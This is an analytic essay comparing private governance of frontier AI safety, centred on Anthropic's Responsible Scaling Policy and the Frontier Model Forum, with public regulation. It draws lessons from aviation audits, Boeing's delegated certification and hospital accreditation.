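# Private governance of AI safety compared with public regulation

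## What private governance is and how it differs from company self-governance

Private governance means rules, checks and sanctions that a body outside both the company and the state applies to the company. For example, accreditors inspect hospitals, and insurers attach conditions to the factories they cover. Public regulation means binding rules, based on statute, that a government body or the courts enforce. In AI, the relevant companies are the frontier developers, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models. Whether outside bodies can hold these firms to safety rules, alongside public regulation or in its place, is an open question.

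In company self-governance, a company writes and applies its own safety policy and can change it. In industry self-regulation, competitors agree on rules for their whole industry, usually through an association. Private governance begins when the company no longer controls the body in charge of the rules. In a hybrid scheme, private bodies check compliance and a statute gives their findings legal effect.

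| Arrangement | Who can change the rule | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company self-governance | The company | The company itself |
| Industry self-regulation | The member companies, jointly | Their association, at most by expulsion |
| Private governance | An outside body, such as an accreditor or insurer | That body, by withdrawing a certificate, cover or a contract |
| Hybrid scheme | The private body, within limits in a statute | The private body and the state together |
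| Public regulation | A legislature or agency | An agency or court, with fines, orders or loss of a licence |

The boundaries between the rows are not sharp, and scholars do not all draw them in the same places. Hemphill and Longstreet (2023), in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, use a scale that runs from unregulated markets to direct government ownership. They use "self-regulation" for both a single firm's standards and a whole industry's, and they classify both as private governance.

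The policy researcher Dean Ball uses an even broader definition. In *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he defines the term as "all the governing activity that happens outside of formal governments", which includes families. He argues for relying on private governance because nobody yet knows how to evaluate AI systems properly, so the first rules will be wrong and will need quick revision. Governments revise rules slowly, and Ball thinks they should, because they can imprison people. He thinks private bodies are freer to experiment because they lack that power. He grants that this requires the public to trust the AI field with a good deal of power, and he wants transparency rules and government oversight in return.

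Ball's definition is a reasonable account of where order comes from, but it is less useful for comparing private rules with public ones. That comparison depends on whether anyone can hold a company to a rule it would rather drop, and the answer differs between in-house policies and outside accreditors, which his definition groups together. Ball himself separates private governance from "industry governance" and wants a range of other people involved. The narrower meaning makes that separation part of the definition.

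### One company's policy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a well-documented example of self-governance. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed that version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

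One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will treat it as met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the other, the company will "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Doubling means two years of progress in one year. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, a doubled year brings a gain of nine times nine, or 81-fold. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to hiring or extra computing power, and the trend must look likely to steepen further.

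On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through three versions of the company's share prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. It based the November 10 determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. The day before, in the technical document for its new Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic did not specify in the prospectus which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected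 from them.

None of this suggests bad faith, since declaring a threshold met on the basis of a forecast errs on the side of caution. But Anthropic held every power involved. It wrote the threshold, reworded it in April and again in July, and then decided when it had crossed it. The July change made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the onset of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had thought it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by July 15, but METR could not make that judgment official.

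Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", a member of staff, make the final decision on risk and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a role in choosing directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway. The same two officials propose changes to the policy's text, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust counts here as part of the company rather than as an outside check because, on Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule it.

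Anthropic has amended the policy eight times, including five times in 2026. The February 2026 rewrite was the most significant. GovAI, a research institute, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards. The current text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

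Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic did keep some conditional promises, such as a promise to delay if it had clear evidence of a lead over every competitor. Its argument is serious, but it did not have to persuade anyone outside the company.

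In a smaller episode, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It disclosed all this voluntarily and judged the risk minimal. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That may well be right, but a company bound by someone else's rules cannot normally extend a deadline it has missed.

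The same pattern holds for the company's safety goals. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a goal of finding more ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that, by its own assessment, it completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early, and took it off the list on October 19.

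### What an outside body would change

Suppose a standards body had owned the text. Anthropic could still have argued for a six-month interval, or for an end to the pause commitment, but it would have had to convince people with nothing riding on its next release, and the old rule would have applied in the meantime. The price is expertise. Anthropic has needed several attempts to define its acceleration threshold, and most of the people who understand why it is hard work for developers. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, describe this as a technical deficit on the government's side; a private standards body would start with a milder form of it. (Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit for which Ball has also consulted, and their article is a case for government-licensed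 private verifiers, so they have a position to defend.)

An outside body that controlled only the threshold decision would need the evidence behind it. Zinner reports that METR, which had deep access, listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing. A body with both access and authority could have made its own decision on its own schedule. It could also settle whether November's determination, which concerns future models, triggers a full outside review. Anthropic must complete such a review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. Whether a determination about future models triggers that requirement depends on how the policy is interpreted, which the responsible scaling officer decides.

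Punishment is harder to hand over to an outside body. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously, prohibits retaliation, and promises to tell its board about serious cases, but the policy gives no outsider the power to penalize the company. An outside body could publish an adverse finding or withdraw a certificate, though either step would hurt the company only if someone else acted on it.

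Another effect, perhaps the largest, is on competition between developers. If one body held every frontier developer to the same rule, Anthropic's reason for giving up its pause commitment would lose much of its force, because its rivals would have to stop too. A voluntary scheme binds only the firms that join. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate, with auditors and standards bodies working through voluntary means until that is in place.

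### The Frontier Model Forum

Industry self-regulation is one attempt to bring rival companies under shared rules. Hemphill and Longstreet use a standard definition in which an industry-level organisation, such as a trade association, both sets rules for its firms and enforces them. The closest equivalent among frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes guidance on safety testing and on how to write policies like Anthropic's, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

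This kind of sharing is useful because a weakness in one company's model often turns up in another's, but it falls well short of the textbook definition of private governance. The member companies fund the forum, so they could weaken any rule it wrote. A developer also doesn't need to be a member to release a model, so expulsion would do little more than embarrass it.

### The tools, and what failure costs

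Outside bodies work with a fairly short list of tools. The useful thing to ask about each is what a company loses by failing.

- **Standards** are written descriptions of good practice. Falling short of one costs nothing until a customer, an insurer or a court asks about it.
- **Audits** are outside examinations of whether a company's claims are true or its practices meet a standard. A bad result costs whatever its readers choose to do about it, so an audit that the company may keep secret can cost nothing at all.
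- **Certification** is an outside body's formal statement that a company or product meets a standard. A company that fails loses the certificate, and with it the buyers who insist on one.
- **Accreditation** is formal recognition that an organisation is competent. A hospital without it can lose its main source of payment; an auditor without it can find that nobody accepts its certificates.
- **Insurance conditions** are safety terms in a policy. Breaking them can mean a higher premium, a refusal to renew or, worst of all, an unpaid claim after an accident.
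- **Contract terms** let a customer or supplier demand safety measures. The company stands to lose the deal, and perhaps to pay damages as well.
- **Membership rules** bind firms that join an association. Expulsion costs them shared information and standing, which amounts to little unless membership is a condition of doing business.

Insurers and customers can directly reduce a company's income. With most other tools, the penalty depends on someone else reading the checker's finding and acting on it. Hemphill and Longstreet, who are sympathetic to private governance, concede that "soft law" of this kind lacks effective enforcement and has to work through incentives. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that insurers could provide such incentives by offering cheaper cover to developers who pass verification, and that large buyers, including governments, could refuse to buy from those who do not.

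### How much law lies underneath

Many schemes called private governance depend on a statute. Hadfield and Freedman give the example of FINRA, a private nonprofit that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The fire codes of the National Fire Protection Association, another private body, are binding because state fire marshals adopt them into law. Even private insurance depends on public rules, since an insurer cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who pays for the harm. Hadfield and Freedman conclude that every durable precedent they discuss has public authority behind it.

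That goes slightly too far, because private rules can last for decades without a statute of their own. One of their precedents is ICANN, which manages internet domain names and which they describe as working under delegation from the US government. The government let that contract lapse in 2016, and ICANN has carried on. They also discuss the American railways, which agreed on standard time zones among themselves in 1883. Congress wrote the zones into law only in 1918. But these were coordination problems, in which a railway that kept its own time mostly hurt itself. A developer that skips an expensive safety test may gain an advantage, at least for a while, which is the situation Anthropic described when it gave up its pause commitment. The railway precedent is therefore weak support for leaving AI safety to voluntary agreement.

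"Non-statutory" is therefore a matter of degree. At one end, the only law involved is background law, under which courts enforce contracts and punish fraud, and injured people can sue. The White House accord of September 2026, in which developers made voluntary pledges and promised to hire auditors, belongs near this end even though the government is a party to it. Further along, a statute gives a private finding legal consequences. Ball's own certification scheme is of this type because it protects certified developers from some lawsuits, and only a legislature can grant that protection. At the other end, the government licenses the private checkers and can revoke their licences.

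### Six questions to ask of any scheme

Since the label on a scheme reveals so little, it helps to ask the same things of each one:

1. Who writes the standard?
2. Who checks?
3. Who pays the checker?
4. Who can punish?
5. What does the company gain by taking part?
6. Who learns the result?

Anthropic sets the standard in its own policy and does most of the checking. About once a year, it also commissions a third party to review whether it followed its own procedures. It chooses the outside reviewers of its risk reports, with the trust's approval, and bars anyone with a financial interest in the company. No outsider can impose a penalty under the policy. Anthropic gains credibility and some influence over the law. According to GovAI, policies of this type served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The public gets a redacted risk report, in which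 Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions. The full version goes to the board, the trust and at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it went to all staff with regular clearance.

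## Aviation: private audits, shared safety data and delegated certification

Governments regulate commercial aviation at every stage. An airline needs an operating certificate from its own government, and a government must approve each aircraft design and each finished aircraft. Private parties also do a good deal of checking. Airlines submit to audits by their trade association, pilots report their own errors to joint committees, and manufacturers' employees sign approvals on the government's behalf.

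Much of the demand for private audits comes from codeshare agreements, under which one airline sells seats on another's flights under its own flight number. A passenger who books with an American carrier may therefore spend half the journey on a foreign airline that American inspectors seldom see. The American carrier's reputation depends on flights it does not operate, overseen by a foreign regulator that may be excellent or barely functioning. Insurers and leasing companies, which have money at stake in the aircraft, face the same problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for all countries but leaves each country to enforce them.

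A crash also frightens passengers away from airlines that had nothing to do with it. Mills (2016), in *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance*, traces the industry's safety programmes partly to a rising global accident rate and a growing public belief, around the turn of the century, that flying was unsafe. Most people who understand airline maintenance or flight control software work in the industry, so a scheme that needs their knowledge usually has to involve their employers.

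### The airline association's audit

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) represents more than 370 airlines, which carry about 85% of the world's air traffic. It developed its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in response to a complaint about the cost of duplicate inspections. In the 1990s, each prospective partner wanted to do its own inspection of an airline with its own checklist, and none could reuse another's results. According to Mills, IATA estimated that this duplication cost more than $3 billion over the decade. In 2001, IATA set up a group to design a single audit that everyone could accept.

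IATA writes the standards, which now number 916. Under IATA's *IOSA Program Manual* (2024), they come mainly from ICAO's rules and IATA's own publications. An oversight group reviews changes, but the head of IOSA, an IATA official, has final approval. Where a standard draws on both American and European regulations, IATA adopts the less stringent of the two. Mills credits IOSA with exceeding most of ICAO's requirements, which are the global minimum, but its standards are sometimes weaker than the stricter of the American and European regulations.

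The audit takes at least 30 auditor-days, equivalent to six people working for five days. The auditors cover eight areas, including flight operations, maintenance and cargo. They check procedures and documents but do not physically inspect the aircraft, according to *IATA Operational Safety Audit*, a reference article. The airline must correct every failure to meet a standard, and IATA must verify the corrections, before the airline enters a public registry. Registration lasts 24 months. During that time, IATA can order an extra audit at the airline's expense, for instance after an accident.

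The airline pays for ordinary audits too. It also covers the auditors' travel and lodging, a change that IATA's *Risk-Based IOSA Executive Brief* presents as a way to keep fees stable. But IATA waived its management fees in 2005, when few airlines were signing up, and Mills reports that IATA agreed to pay for audits in full when it made them compulsory for members in 2009.

An airline that fails the IOSA audit loses its place on the registry and, if it belongs to IATA, its membership. Twenty-three airlines lost their membership because of the 2009 rule. IATA therefore has a real sanction, whereas expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would mostly embarrass a developer. But 94 of the 449 airlines on the registry in May 2026 were not IATA members (IATA, 2026), so the threat of expulsion cannot explain why they pay for an audit. They probably do so to gain access to business. Airlines use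 IOSA to vet codeshare partners and the carriers whose aircraft and crews they hire. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses it when approving foreign codeshare partners, and the European Union's aviation agency uses it when authorising foreign airlines.

IATA cannot ground airlines, so one that fails its audit can keep flying on its home government's certificate, though with fewer partners. The rules also allow delays. IATA can extend a renewal deadline by up to 120 days if it accepts that there are extenuating circumstances, and it cannot remove an airline that disputes its removal until the dispute procedure has ended.

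The public can see whether an airline is on the registry, sometimes with a short note about its status, but not how narrowly it passed. The audit report belongs to the airline, which decides who may read it. Even a regulator that asks IATA for a report needs the airline's permission, and IATA refuses access to any party whose legal obligations could force it to make the report public. The reason for this secrecy is that airlines share reports more readily when they control them. IATA says sharing has avoided more than 6,400 duplicate audits.

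Private audits can keep pressure on an airline to meet safety standards when a political crisis distracts its government, because its partners' requirements do not depend on who runs the ministry. During Egypt's uprising in early 2011, the country's top aviation safety official became acting prime minister. A writer for the Flight Safety Foundation who had just been in Cairo expected the safety system to keep working for a while because EgyptAir still had to meet IATA's audit standards for its codeshare partners.

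### Who should employ the auditors

Until recently, IATA accredited outside firms to do the audits rather than doing them itself. There were four such firms by the time one of them, ARGUS PROS, published its *PROS Support Program White Paper* (2024). In the last phase of this arrangement, IATA assigned the firms in rotation, and under the previous edition of its *IOSA Program Manual*, an airline could reject an assigned firm only once. Rotation limits the risk that a company will shop around for a lenient auditor. Researchers have since measured this risk in other industries through experiments on auditors' pay.

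IATA phased these firms out by the end of 2024 and now engages the auditors directly. Airlines can no longer choose among auditors, which should help. But IATA now writes the standards, employs the auditors and keeps the registry, and its member airlines elect its board. IOSA is therefore industry self-regulation for the 355 or so registered airlines that belong to IATA, but closer to private governance for the 94 that don't, because they have no vote.

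The early results are encouraging. In 2025, IATA carried out 229 audits under its new "risk-based" method and found, on average, twice as many failures as in conventional audits, even though the auditors checked fewer standards. The outside firms may have been missing problems, but the new method also sends auditors to the areas where trouble is most likely, where they would find more whoever employed them. Because IATA changed the employer and the method at the same time, we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed to the increase.

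### Do audited airlines have fewer accidents?

They do, by a wide margin. IATA (2026) gives these rates for 2025:

| Group | Accidents per million flights, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Airlines on the IOSA registry | 0.98 |
| Airlines not on the registry | 2.55 |
| IATA members | 0.72 |
| Non-members | 3.09 |
| Jets, all airlines | 1.03 |
| Turboprops, all airlines | 4.08 |
| Airlines based in North Asia | 0.16 |
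| Airlines based in Africa | 7.86 |

Accidents here include those that caused serious damage but no deaths; eight of the year's 51 were fatal. IATA also says the accident rate for registered airlines has been almost three times better since 2005, and it takes this as proof that the standards improve safety.

The lower half of the table shows the reason for doubt. Turboprops, which are mostly smaller aircraft on shorter routes, had four times the accident rate of jets. African carriers had almost fifty times the rate of North Asian ones. If unregistered airlines fly more turboprops, or fly more often in places with poor runways and weak regulators, they will have more accidents whether or not anyone audits them.

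A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Registered airlines had 30 of the 51 accidents, according to IATA's full safety report (2026). Unregistered airlines had the other 21, at a rate of 2.55 per million flights, which implies that they made about 8.2 million flights. Turboprops worldwide had 15 accidents in about 3.7 million flights. If unregistered airlines flew all the turboprops and made the rest of their flights on jets, and audits had no effect, their expected rate would be about 2.4 accidents per million flights, and registered airlines would have the jet average of 1.03. Both rates are very close to the real ones.

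The calculation shows that the mix of aircraft could produce most of such a gap even if the audits had no effect, and it leaves out geography. But the assumption is extreme, because many registered airlines fly turboprops, so the calculation does not show that the audit is useless.

IATA membership further complicates the comparison. IATA members had 21 accidents in 2025. If every member was on the registry, as nearly all were, then registered non-members had the remaining nine. The published rates imply that these airlines made only about 1.5 million flights, so they had roughly six accidents per million, a higher rate than airlines outside the registry. Nine accidents are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the same subtraction gives only one accident in 2023 and one in 2024, which shows that a comparison based on a single year is unreliable.

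Some of this selection is by design. Mills quotes a motto that IATA officials had while drafting the standards: "every well managed airline would meet the IOSA standards". If so, the registry separates well-managed airlines from the rest at least as much as it improves them. That is enough for an airline choosing a codeshare partner, but a government that wants its weaker airlines to improve needs evidence that the audit changes them. Getting that evidence would require following the same airlines before and after their first audit, or comparing airlines with similar fleets and routes.

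### Reporting errors without punishment

An audit every two years may find a weak procedure, but it will not reveal that a pilot misheard an altitude and corrected the mistake before anyone noticed. Employees have the most reason to keep quiet about such events, even though airlines have the most to learn from them.

In the United States, a pilot, mechanic or dispatcher who has made a mistake can report it through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), normally within a day or so. Each airline's programme is based on a written agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union. An event review committee, with one member from each party, decides by consensus whether to accept the report. If the committee accepts it, the employee may have to retrain, but the FAA does not seek a fine or suspend the employee's licence, and the airline agrees not to use the report as grounds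 for discipline. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

The FAA gives up fewer penalties than it seems to, because in many cases the report is the only evidence that anything happened. In return, the agency learns about a confusing chart or a badly worded clearance while the problem is still minor.

The FAA's seat on the committee matters because the most valuable protection for a pilot who reports is a promise not to act against the pilot's licence, which only the government can make. An airline can still encourage reporting by promising not to sack staff. British Airways had run its own non-punitive system since 1991, and reports rose from 2,500 in 1992 to more than 8,000 in 1999 as staff came to trust it. Congress has also helped by shielding voluntarily submitted safety information from public disclosure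 and, in 2018, by creating a presumption that the committee should accept a report.

Even with that backing, the arrangement can break down. In the late 2000s, pilots' programmes at several carriers, including American and Delta, lapsed for a time because unions and managers could not agree on discipline.

Too much trust can also do harm. Mills and Reiss (2017), in *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, studied the FAA's voluntary disclosure programmes and found that trust varied by region, often with the local regulator's enforcement style. They argue that trust is necessary but can lead regulators to ignore warning signs, citing Southwest Airlines as an example. In 2007 Southwest disclosed, under a programme for companies rather than individuals, that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks. It then kept flying them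 for more than a week, and an FAA supervisor let it do so. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. Southwest had reported the problem as the programme intended, but the regulator had been unwilling to act on the report.

### Whether such programmes replace public rules

Russell Mills, a public administration scholar, has studied both kinds of programme. In *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships*, a report on three of the FAA's voluntary programmes, Mills concluded that they make a worthwhile contribution to safety but should complement ordinary regulation rather than replace it. In the later study, which covers IATA's programmes, Mills goes further and argues that when industry and government share a goal, private programmes "can complement or even replace existing public sector regulatory regimes".

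The evidence that private audits complement public regulation is good. IATA completed only 39 IOSA audits in 2004 and had trouble persuading its own members to sign up. That autumn the FAA announced that it would accept IOSA when American airlines took on foreign partners. In 2006 ICAO published guidance telling regulators and airlines to set up self-auditing. Many lacked the staff to do so, and demand for IOSA grew sharply. Most of the growth came after official recognition, whereas Mills had expected governments to recognise a private scheme once enough firms had joined.

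There is less evidence that private audits replaced public ones. Mills writes that IOSA took the place of redundant public audits, but most of the duplicate audits in the study's account were ones that airlines carried out on each other. No government in that account stopped licensing its airlines because IATA had audited them. IOSA replaced one private check with another, and the FAA decided whether the new one was good enough.

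In the study's second case, British Airways began pooling anonymous incident reports with other airlines, but it worried about its legal position if another carrier's data became public, and in 2001 it handed the system to IATA. By 2013 the database, called STEADES, received more than 160,000 reports a year from 177 airlines. IATA restricted access to it, partly because people can mistake a rise in reports for a rise in danger when it actually reflects greater trust. European regulators complained that they could not see everything the airlines could. In 2014 the European Parliament ordered the creation of a public system, and IATA objected that people would report less if regulators might use the reports against them. Mills argues that success can threaten private programmes of this sort, because a government that sees one working comes under pressure to build its own.

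Another interpretation is that the Parliament wanted the public's regulator to have access to the best safety data in Europe, which was in a database that the regulated companies controlled. Mills, writing soon afterwards, could not yet tell whether reporting had suffered.

Both of Mills's IATA cases are programmes that survived and grew under a single association, and the study relies heavily on that association's own documents. The cases show how private and public bodies can work together when things go well, but they are less informative about industries where those bodies do not share a goal. An airline usually loses passengers and aircraft quickly when one of its planes crashes, but a frontier developer that skips a safety test may not suffer the consequences so soon, and the harm may fall on people who never used the product.

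### Delegated certification

In the arrangements described so far, the checkers work for someone other than the company, or at least share the decision with outsiders. Aircraft certification in the United States is different. Federal law lets the FAA delegate some of its functions to private persons, and for large manufacturers it does so through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Boeing employs and pays the unit's members.

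Aircraft certification involves two documents that are often confused in public discussion. A type certificate is a one-time approval of a design. An airworthiness certificate approves one finished aircraft, and every aircraft needs its own before delivery.

To certify a design, the manufacturer and the FAA first agree which regulations apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The FAA decides which findings of compliance to make itself and which to delegate. The company's engineers then produce the tests and analyses, and colleagues in its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit review the delegated parts and sign that they comply. The FAA issues the type certificate based on the whole file. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer as reviewers, and they answered to the agency. Since Boeing's ODA began in 2009, the company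 has selected and managed the reviewers itself.

The FAA delegates certification work for practical reasons. A new airliner requires thousands of compliance findings, the manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and the FAA would need a far larger staff to do the work alone. Delegation also makes certification faster for the company. Its obvious weakness is that an employee who finds a problem has to report it against the employer's interests.

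That weakness contributed to the certification failure behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Boeing had given the MAX new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both accidents a false reading triggered it repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The FAA had delegated much of the assessment of this system to Boeing.

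The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020, after an investigation of about eighteen months. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The investigators found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. They also documented several instances in which Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency failed to alert it to possible safety or certification problems. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of these employees who responded reported perceiving undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

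Boeing also had a commercial incentive not to draw attention to a new flight control function, because doing so would have made regulators more likely to require simulator training for 737 pilots moving to the MAX. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to avoid that training, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it.

The House committee blamed delegation only in part. Its staff also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing, so more public employees would not necessarily have helped. The FAA had also found the MAX compliant with its regulations, which the staff took as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

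Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but returned some control to the FAA. The FAA must now approve individual members of a manufacturer's unit and assign them advisers from its own staff. Company managers who interfere with the unit's work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about a new design, and the FAA must examine the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates findings on critical features. The law also required an expert review of safety culture at companies with delegated powers. The review panel reported on Boeing in February 2024 and made 53 recommendations. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit to protect its members better, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

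### Boeing's powers in 2025 and 2026

Congress rewrote the rules for designs. Separately, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for individual 787s in 2022, because of production defects. FAA inspectors took over the final checks.

The agency has since reversed both decisions in stages. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years after seeing improvement in most of the areas it reviewed, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*. FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from September 29, 2025, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. In February 2026 Lee (2026) reported for Bloomberg that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, still thought Boeing had more work to do. On July 17 the agency restored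 Boeing's authority to certify all aircraft of both types, effective July 20. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency raised the monthly limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 47 over the same period.

The FAA based its July decision on eight months of data in which Boeing's inspectors and its own had reached comparable findings about production quality. Having the two alternate weeks is a sensible design, and few regulators test a private checker against a public one so directly. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA would be back the following week and that the company's powers depended on the outcome. It is harder to predict how the unit will behave in 2028, with a long order book and no FAA inspections in alternate weeks.

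The July decision also concerned finished aircraft. The MAX's flaw was in its design, so a faultless final inspection of either crashed aircraft would not have revealed it. For design flaws, the provisions of the 2020 law matter much more than who approves each finished aircraft.

Government inspectors also miss defects. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. Boeing had delivered the aircraft a few months earlier, when the FAA was issuing every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself. By the final check, an interior panel covered the place where the bolts belonged. The accident strengthens the FAA's argument that letting Boeing issue certificates again gives FAA inspectors more time on the factory floor, earlier in production, when someone might notice a missing bolt.

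In November 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of the FAA's own oversight of manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### Private registration before 1926

For a few years, aviation safety checks in the United States were almost entirely private. After the First World War, the army sold off training aircraft cheaply, and pilots toured the country giving rides and stunt shows. No federal law required pilots to have a licence or aircraft to pass an inspection, and state laws were patchy. Insurers who wanted to cover aircraft knew little about the risks. In the early 1920s they turned to Underwriters Laboratories, which already tested electrical goods for them. It set up a voluntary register of aircraft and inspected them for airworthiness.

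The insurers had expertise and a financial reason to use it well, but they had no hold over people who did not want insurance. A touring pilot with a cheap surplus aircraft could skip the inspection and the premium and keep flying. When such a pilot crashed into a crowd, the newspapers did not distinguish between registered and unregistered aircraft, so careful operators lost customers too. Insurers also could not set effective right-of-way rules over a busy airfield, because those rules would have bound only policyholders.

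Manufacturers and airline promoters, working through the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, lobbied for federal regulation because they believed commercial aviation would not attract passengers or capital without it. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, remarked on how unusual it was for an industry to want to be regulated. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, and the Commerce Department began licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and writing traffic rules.

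The licensing requirement at first applied only to pilots who flew in interstate commerce, but the traffic rules applied to everyone in the air.

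## Hospitals: private accreditation backed by Medicare

In American aviation, federal licensing displaced the insurers' voluntary register after 1926. When Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, in 1965, it instead gave legal force to the decisions of a private body that was already inspecting the country's hospitals. Most American hospitals still qualify for Medicare payments by passing a private inspection, usually by the Joint Commission, a nonprofit.

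Private rules are common in medicine partly because the profession organised before governments took much interest in the quality of care. Medical societies were disciplining their members in the nineteenth century, specialists began certifying one another in the 1910s, and few American states licensed hospitals before the Second World War. Another reason is expertise, because although anyone with a checklist can find out whether a hospital has tested its fire alarms, it takes a surgeon to judge whether another surgeon should have operated. Accreditors therefore often hire doctors and nurses who still work in hospitals, whose knowledge is up to date but who sometimes have a conflict of interest.

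Much of the demand for accreditation comes from those who pay for care. A patient with chest pain can't compare hospitals' infection rates on the way to the emergency room, and an insurer that pays for millions of admissions doesn't want to inspect every hospital itself. Accreditation by an outside body partly solves this problem, much as an IATA audit does for an airline choosing a codeshare partner.

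### From a surgeons' list to a federal statute

The American College of Surgeons, founded in 1913, wanted to judge applicants for membership by their case records, but many hospitals' records were too poor for this. In 1917 it drew up a one-page Minimum Standard. A hospital had to organise its doctors into a staff of competent, licensed practitioners who regularly reviewed their results. It also had to keep a proper record for every patient and provide a laboratory and X-ray equipment. The college then inspected 692 hospitals with at least 100 beds, and only 89 passed. Some of the country's best-known hospitals failed, and the college's leaders burned the list in a hotel furnace to keep it from the press.

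The programme was voluntary, but by 1950 more than 3,000 hospitals had won approval and the programme had outgrown the college's budget. In 1951 the college joined with the national associations of hospitals and doctors to set up what became the Joint Commission. The founders paid for inspections at first, and in 1964 the Joint Commission began charging the hospitals. Because the hospitals' own association helped to found and govern it, the Joint Commission started out somewhere between private governance and industry self-regulation.

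Medicare needed thousands of hospitals ready to treat its patients by July 1966, and the federal government had no inspectorate to check them. Congress therefore gave accredited hospitals deemed status, which meant that passing the Joint Commission's inspection counted as meeting nearly all of the government's health and safety requirements. Hospitals could choose inspection by a state agency instead. Congress also barred the government from setting requirements stricter than the Joint Commission's. It removed that limit in 1972, when it also authorised checks on the Joint Commission's work.

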